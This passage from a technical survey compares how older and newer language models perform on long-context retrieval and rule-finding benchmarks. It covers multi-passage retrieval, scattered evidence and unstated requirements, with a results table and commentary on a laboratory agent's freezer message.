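Dividing the work also requires coordination. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), breakdowns in coordination accounted for 41.8% of the failures of a system that divides work this way. The system returned no answer in 24.2% of its failures, compared with 12.7% for a simpler search agent.

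### What newer models have improved

Progress is clearest in literal retrieval. Zhang and colleagues note that leading models can now reliably find a single phrase in more than a million tokens. Picking out the right one of several similar passages is harder. *Long Context Benchmarks*, a March 2026 blog post, lists results for a test with eight such passages. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% between 512,000 and a million tokens. All three models accept a million tokens, so a model's advertised limit is a poor guide to how well it uses a long context.

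The next table compares older and newer models on tests that require more than matching words. *WildTrace* (2026) contains questions about long documents in which the evidence for an answer is spread over several passages. The other tests appeared in earlier sections.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa, 32,000 tokens | GPT-4o: 69.7% | GPT-4.1: 79.8% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, two hops, a million characters | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 6 of 16 | Gemini 3 Flash: 13 of 16 |
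| *WildTrace* | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 61.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 75.3 |
| RuleTrek, end to end | GPT-5.5: 45.5 | GPT-6.1-Sol: 55.3 |
| HANDBOOK.md (stated rules) | Claude Opus 4.8: 21.9% | Claude Opus 5.5: 52.3% |
| Implicit Intelligence | GPT-5: 44.9% | GPT-5.2: 33.7% |

Newer models do better on every test in which the request, a question or a handbook tells the agent what to look for. On Implicit Intelligence, where the agent has to notice the requirement without such help, scores from February 2026 show no steady progress. GPT-5.2-pro did better there than either model in the table, so the newer generation isn't uniformly worse.

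Models still struggle with long texts when the evidence is scattered. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, October 2026) reports results on 6,550 questions with marked evidence. As the text grew, accuracy fell sharply on questions with widely spread evidence but stayed fairly stable when the evidence was in one place. The laboratory agent would therefore probably do better if a single message mentioned both the freezer and the samples.

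Higher scores don't always mean a smaller gap, because a newer model may improve just as much when it is given the rules. RuleTrek allows a rough check. When models had to find the applicable rules themselves, Gemini-2.5-Flash lost 24% of the score it achieved with the rules supplied, GPT-5.5 lost 13% and GPT-6.1-Sol lost 8%. For these three, the gap shrank as the models improved. However, the documents stated those rules explicitly, so the result concerns finding and selecting stated rules.

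FDE-Gym provides the most direct evidence of how recent models handle unstated requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored lower on it when the instruction left out the rules. Both models can infer an unstated rule in ICLWorld, where they know there is one to learn.

Unlike these two benchmarks, Locomo-Plus has the clue hidden in weeks of unrelated conversation. But its whole-conversation scores come from much older models, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would notice the freezer message.
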